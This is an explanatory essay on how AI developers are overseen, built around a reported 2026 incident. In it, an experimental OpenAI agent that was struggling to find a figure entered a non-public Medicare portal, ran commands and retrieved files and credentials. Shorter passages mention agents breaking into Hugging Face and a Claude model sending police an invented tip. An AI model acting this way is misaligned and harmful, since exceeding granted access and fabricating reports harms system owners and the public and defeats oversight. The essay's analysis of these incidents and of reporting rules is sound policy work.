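Internal overseers rarely have to publish their decisions. OpenAI's safety committee has formally delayed two models, but outsiders don't know which ones. Some secrecy is reasonable for security, but when a committee discloses nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has stopped a dangerous model or hardly met.

Companies also choose many of the people who oversee them, which can weaken oversight even when a company wants it to be strong. Executives tend to appoint people whose judgement they respect, and those people are likely to agree with them about which risks are worth taking. Governments may appoint regulators for no better reasons, but voters can remove a government.

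The people a product harms usually have no say. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, points out that about 30 percent of Anthropic's prospectus describes risks, but only as possible costs to the company and its shareholders. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, worked with the charity Oxfam on a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed by each. The people listed include someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content.

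Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harms to everyone else. In it, the company would say who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule the AI. This would fill a gap, but the company would again be writing about itself, and readers would need some way to check its claims.

### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when

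In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. According to the company's account, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure, so it got into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

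Most of the dates below come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, adds some of the later steps.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5am | The agent enters the portal |
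| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cyber security team finds the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out |
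| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

The public found out 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice what its model had done, and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. The government took the last 14. A law requiring prompt reports would mainly shorten the middle period, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. To notice incidents sooner, developers would have to monitor their models better during training.

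OpenAI deserves some credit for finding the Services Australia breach. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. Services Australia had apparently noticed nothing, so without that review the breach might never have been discovered.

OpenAI's next step is much harder to defend. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, had published a notice about the Hugging Face break-in on 24 July, so OpenAI had an obvious place to call. Instead, it wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, also says Altman did not mention the breach when they met in September.

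OpenAI's first account was also milder than its later one. In the email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. On 28 September, its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) included credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but Services Australia had to judge the email's urgency largely from the first account.

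The breach also went beyond Medicare. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company also told Victoria's health department on 10 September and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September. It did not tell the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare until 24 September, the day of Albanese's announcement. The agents seem to have downloaded only public material from the institute, though they also tried and failed to get past its access controls.

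It is unclear whether anyone responsible for overseeing OpenAI knew sooner. The chronology's August entry mentions the security team, but not the directors or the Safety and Security Committee. METR, the outside evaluator, published its report on the Hugging Face break-in about two weeks after OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach. If OpenAI did not tell METR, the evaluator finished its investigation without knowing that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government system a month earlier.

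The government was slow too. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", but it also found that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks better than a novel incident like this one. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November but at first withheld the report. Still, a senator's request made officials' emails public within two months of the announcement, while nobody outside OpenAI has a comparable right to see the company's messages from August.

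### What parliament got from the companies

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

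Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Three days later, Anthropic disclosed that during a test, one of its Claude models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic may have reported the tip soon after finding it, consistent with what Orr said, but the police would still have waited two months.

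Orr also said Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He could not say whether customers had used Claude to gain such access, because of the company's "zero data retention" policy. Such a policy protects customers' privacy but limits what later investigations can find.

Australia plans to make AI breach reporting mandatory and create a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also wants "significant penalties". The details could change, because the review asked the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting and legislation is not due until 2027.

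The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. This could matter because OpenAI says the breach was unintentional, and prosecutors often have to prove intent in a hacking case. Under the new offence, they might need to show only that the company failed to take reasonable precautions.

### Whether ethics bodies hold back the law

*How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) defines ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting accordingly. The definition leaves out a company's motives because outsiders can observe only its behaviour. The paper describes an ethics office as merely symbolic if it has no power inside the company.

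Organisation theory offers a test of whether an ethics office has power. An office has power if it helps the company cope with uncertainty, if the company cannot easily replace it, and if its work is central to what other departments do. Closing such an office would seriously disrupt the company. Google's outside council plainly failed this test, and the ethics team that Microsoft closed in 2023 while rushing out new AI products seems to have failed it too. However, the test doesn't measure how an office uses its power. A review office that every product team depends on might use its position to approve launches with little scrutiny.

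Biddle and colleagues write that a symbolic office might "forestall government attempts to regulate the industry". Lawmakers have limited time, and a problem that companies appear to be handling can seem less urgent.

The best evidence that voluntary action by companies can weaken support for regulation comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford University ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, particularly when every company in an industry took part. But the participants were reacting to descriptions in a survey, and officials writing a real law would hear from many other people.

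There is little direct evidence on whether AI companies' internal safeguards affect regulation. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and a digital rights advocate told the magazine that the company was in effect asking officials to trust it to regulate itself. The final law gave such models a separate set of duties. But other companies and several governments had also wanted lighter rules, so OpenAI's internal safeguards may not have affected the outcome.

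California also offers little support for the theory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but he mainly objected that it singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict AI safety bill.

Companies' own policies may have weakened SB 53 by serving as its template. The act requires large developers to write a safety framework and follow it, as several already said they did, but lets them decide most of what the framework contains. It is unclear whether this hurt the public, because without those earlier frameworks legislators would have had less to build on and might have passed a weaker law or none.

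### The case for letting companies oversee themselves

Insiders usually know more than any regulator. The Australian review criticized OpenAI but accepted that AI developers know best how their models behave. Gadinis argues that this is why Anthropic writes its own rules, since policymakers lag far behind. Insiders can also act sooner. OpenAI slowed its work on the Astra model in August 2026 under its own framework, without waiting for a government to investigate.

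Confidential advice can also be franker. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". An adviser who expects a memo to be used in court has a reason to make it vaguer, or to raise the worry only in conversation.

These are good reasons to have internal overseers, but weaker reasons to have no external ones. OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August, yet the company took four weeks to send an email. Outside reporting rules can cover an incident like this while leaving candid internal advice private.

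Companies with internal oversight have also asked for legislation, which is evidence that avoiding government involvement is not their only aim. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five developers.

| Developer | Check before release | Power to block a release | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models | Yes, for significant catastrophic risk | Independent assessors, assigned at random |
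| OpenAI | An existing federal centre does the testing | Not addressed | Yes, under state laws |
| Google | Developers certify themselves to a new body | No general power | Annual, by established audit firms |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator licenses models | Yes, by refusing a licence | Tied to the licence |
| Meta | None, but the government sees models during training | No | Not mentioned |

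The companies disagree most about who should make the final decision. Google would have developers vouch for their own models, while Anthropic would let an agency overrule them. Meta opposes any review before release, arguing that delaying a model "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead.

Companies can also ask for regulation out of self-interest. Large developers can afford audits that a small competitor might struggle to pay for, and a company may prefer rules it already meets. Kwon offered OpenAI's support for mandatory breach reporting only after Australia exposed the company's late report. Still, Anthropic is asking for an agency that could block its most valuable product, which is hard to explain as a way of avoiding oversight.

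### What outside bodies can now require

Besides protecting whistleblowers, SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

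SB 53 makes internal oversight more visible, but the company still decides what is safe enough. It can face a penalty for breaking its own published rules. The public sees only part of that oversight, because companies can redact trade secrets and security details, and the state keeps individual incident reports confidential. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident, because the act's definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the breach is not known to have hurt anyone.

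The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more power. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this group. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

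Under the AI Act, the developer's own staff still do most of the safety work. The Act mainly opens internal oversight to officials, who can step in if the company gets it wrong. The public sees much less. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the detailed technical documents go to the AI Office. The duties also centre on models that companies put on the European market, so they might be hard to apply to an experimental model like the one in the Medicare case.

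The US federal government has shown that it can override an AI developer. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary scheme to give officials access to the top models up to 30 days before release, and said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice.

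For almost three weeks, neither Anthropic's executives nor the directors its trust had chosen could put those models back on sale. The government had replaced the company's judgement with its own, but the decision was no easier to examine. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the access scheme. Officials may have seen a serious danger, but the same government had clashed with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so outsiders have good reason to want the evidence. The scheme also deals with models headed for release, whereas OpenAI never meant to release the model that entered the Medicare portal.

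### A standards body for the industry

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are trying to create an oversight body that would sit between company and government. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the plan to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The organisation would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from the industry, because the body would need expensive computing power and staff who could otherwise work for a developer.

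An industry-funded oversight body can still have power. Brokers fund FINRA, but the law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to be members, so expulsion can end a firm's business. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and can review its penalties. A voluntary body for AI would have much less power, since a developer that disliked a test result could leave.

After the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, the chemical industry adopted a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside the programme. They suggest that without penalties, an industry body can attract companies that are more interested in benefiting from its reputation than in meeting its standards.

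Google's version of the AI body would have government supervision, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. But developers would certify their own models to the body before a "significantly more capable" release. That falls short of the independent testing Hassabis called for. Federal backing is also uncertain, because President Donald Trump has dismissed warnings about AI risk as "hoaxes".

Smaller developers worry about who will be in charge. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails, and that "the dispute is over who writes them". Gomez has a commercial interest in this complaint, but the three planners would be writing rules for companies that had no say in them. Giving seats to smaller developers and to people with no stake in any of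 the companies would partly address the complaint.

### An independent evaluator

Gadinis breaks self-regulation into three tasks: writing rules, applying them to particular decisions, and monitoring what happens afterwards. He thinks Anthropic does well on the first two but remains vulnerable on the third. In corporate scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew about the failure well before outsiders did. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

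He therefore looks to an independent evaluator to do the monitoring. The evaluator could catch failures that a company would prefer to hide, and some that the company has missed, but only if it has enough access. METR's experience at OpenAI is a warning, because OpenAI chose the evaluator, supplied data for a limited period and later fired the employee who had been METR's main technical contact.

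Anthropic's proposal to assign assessors at random would address part of this problem, because a developer could not choose a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence for the idea from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

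The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people re-check some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, random assignment may explain only part of the improvement. Pollution is also far easier to measure than the chance that a model will misbehave.

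Google's audits would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own stated process. That is easier to judge and would catch broken promises, but a company with an undemanding process could pass every year. Such an auditor might have found nothing wrong with OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach if the company's rules had set no deadline for telling the victim.

### The antitrust objection

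Competitors who agree to slow down may break the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint pause would keep new products off the market. A safety motive is a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society and refused to let it defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe.

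On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support. Six days later chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs will probably need more evidence than public statements, since executives can say similar things without having made an agreement. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage talks about safety.

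Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said the work did not have to wait for one. Both could be partly right, because the legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Companies hardly restrict competition if they warn one another about a dangerous behaviour or share a way to test for it. An agreement on release dates or the size of training runs is much riskier, and would also help the leading companies stay ahead of others like Cohere. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

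Developers could avoid much of the problem by asking a government to set the limit. American law generally protects joint lobbying, even for rules that would reduce competition, and companies that each obey a regulator's order have not made a deal with one another. People outside the industry could also question the officials who set the limit, challenge them in court or vote them out.
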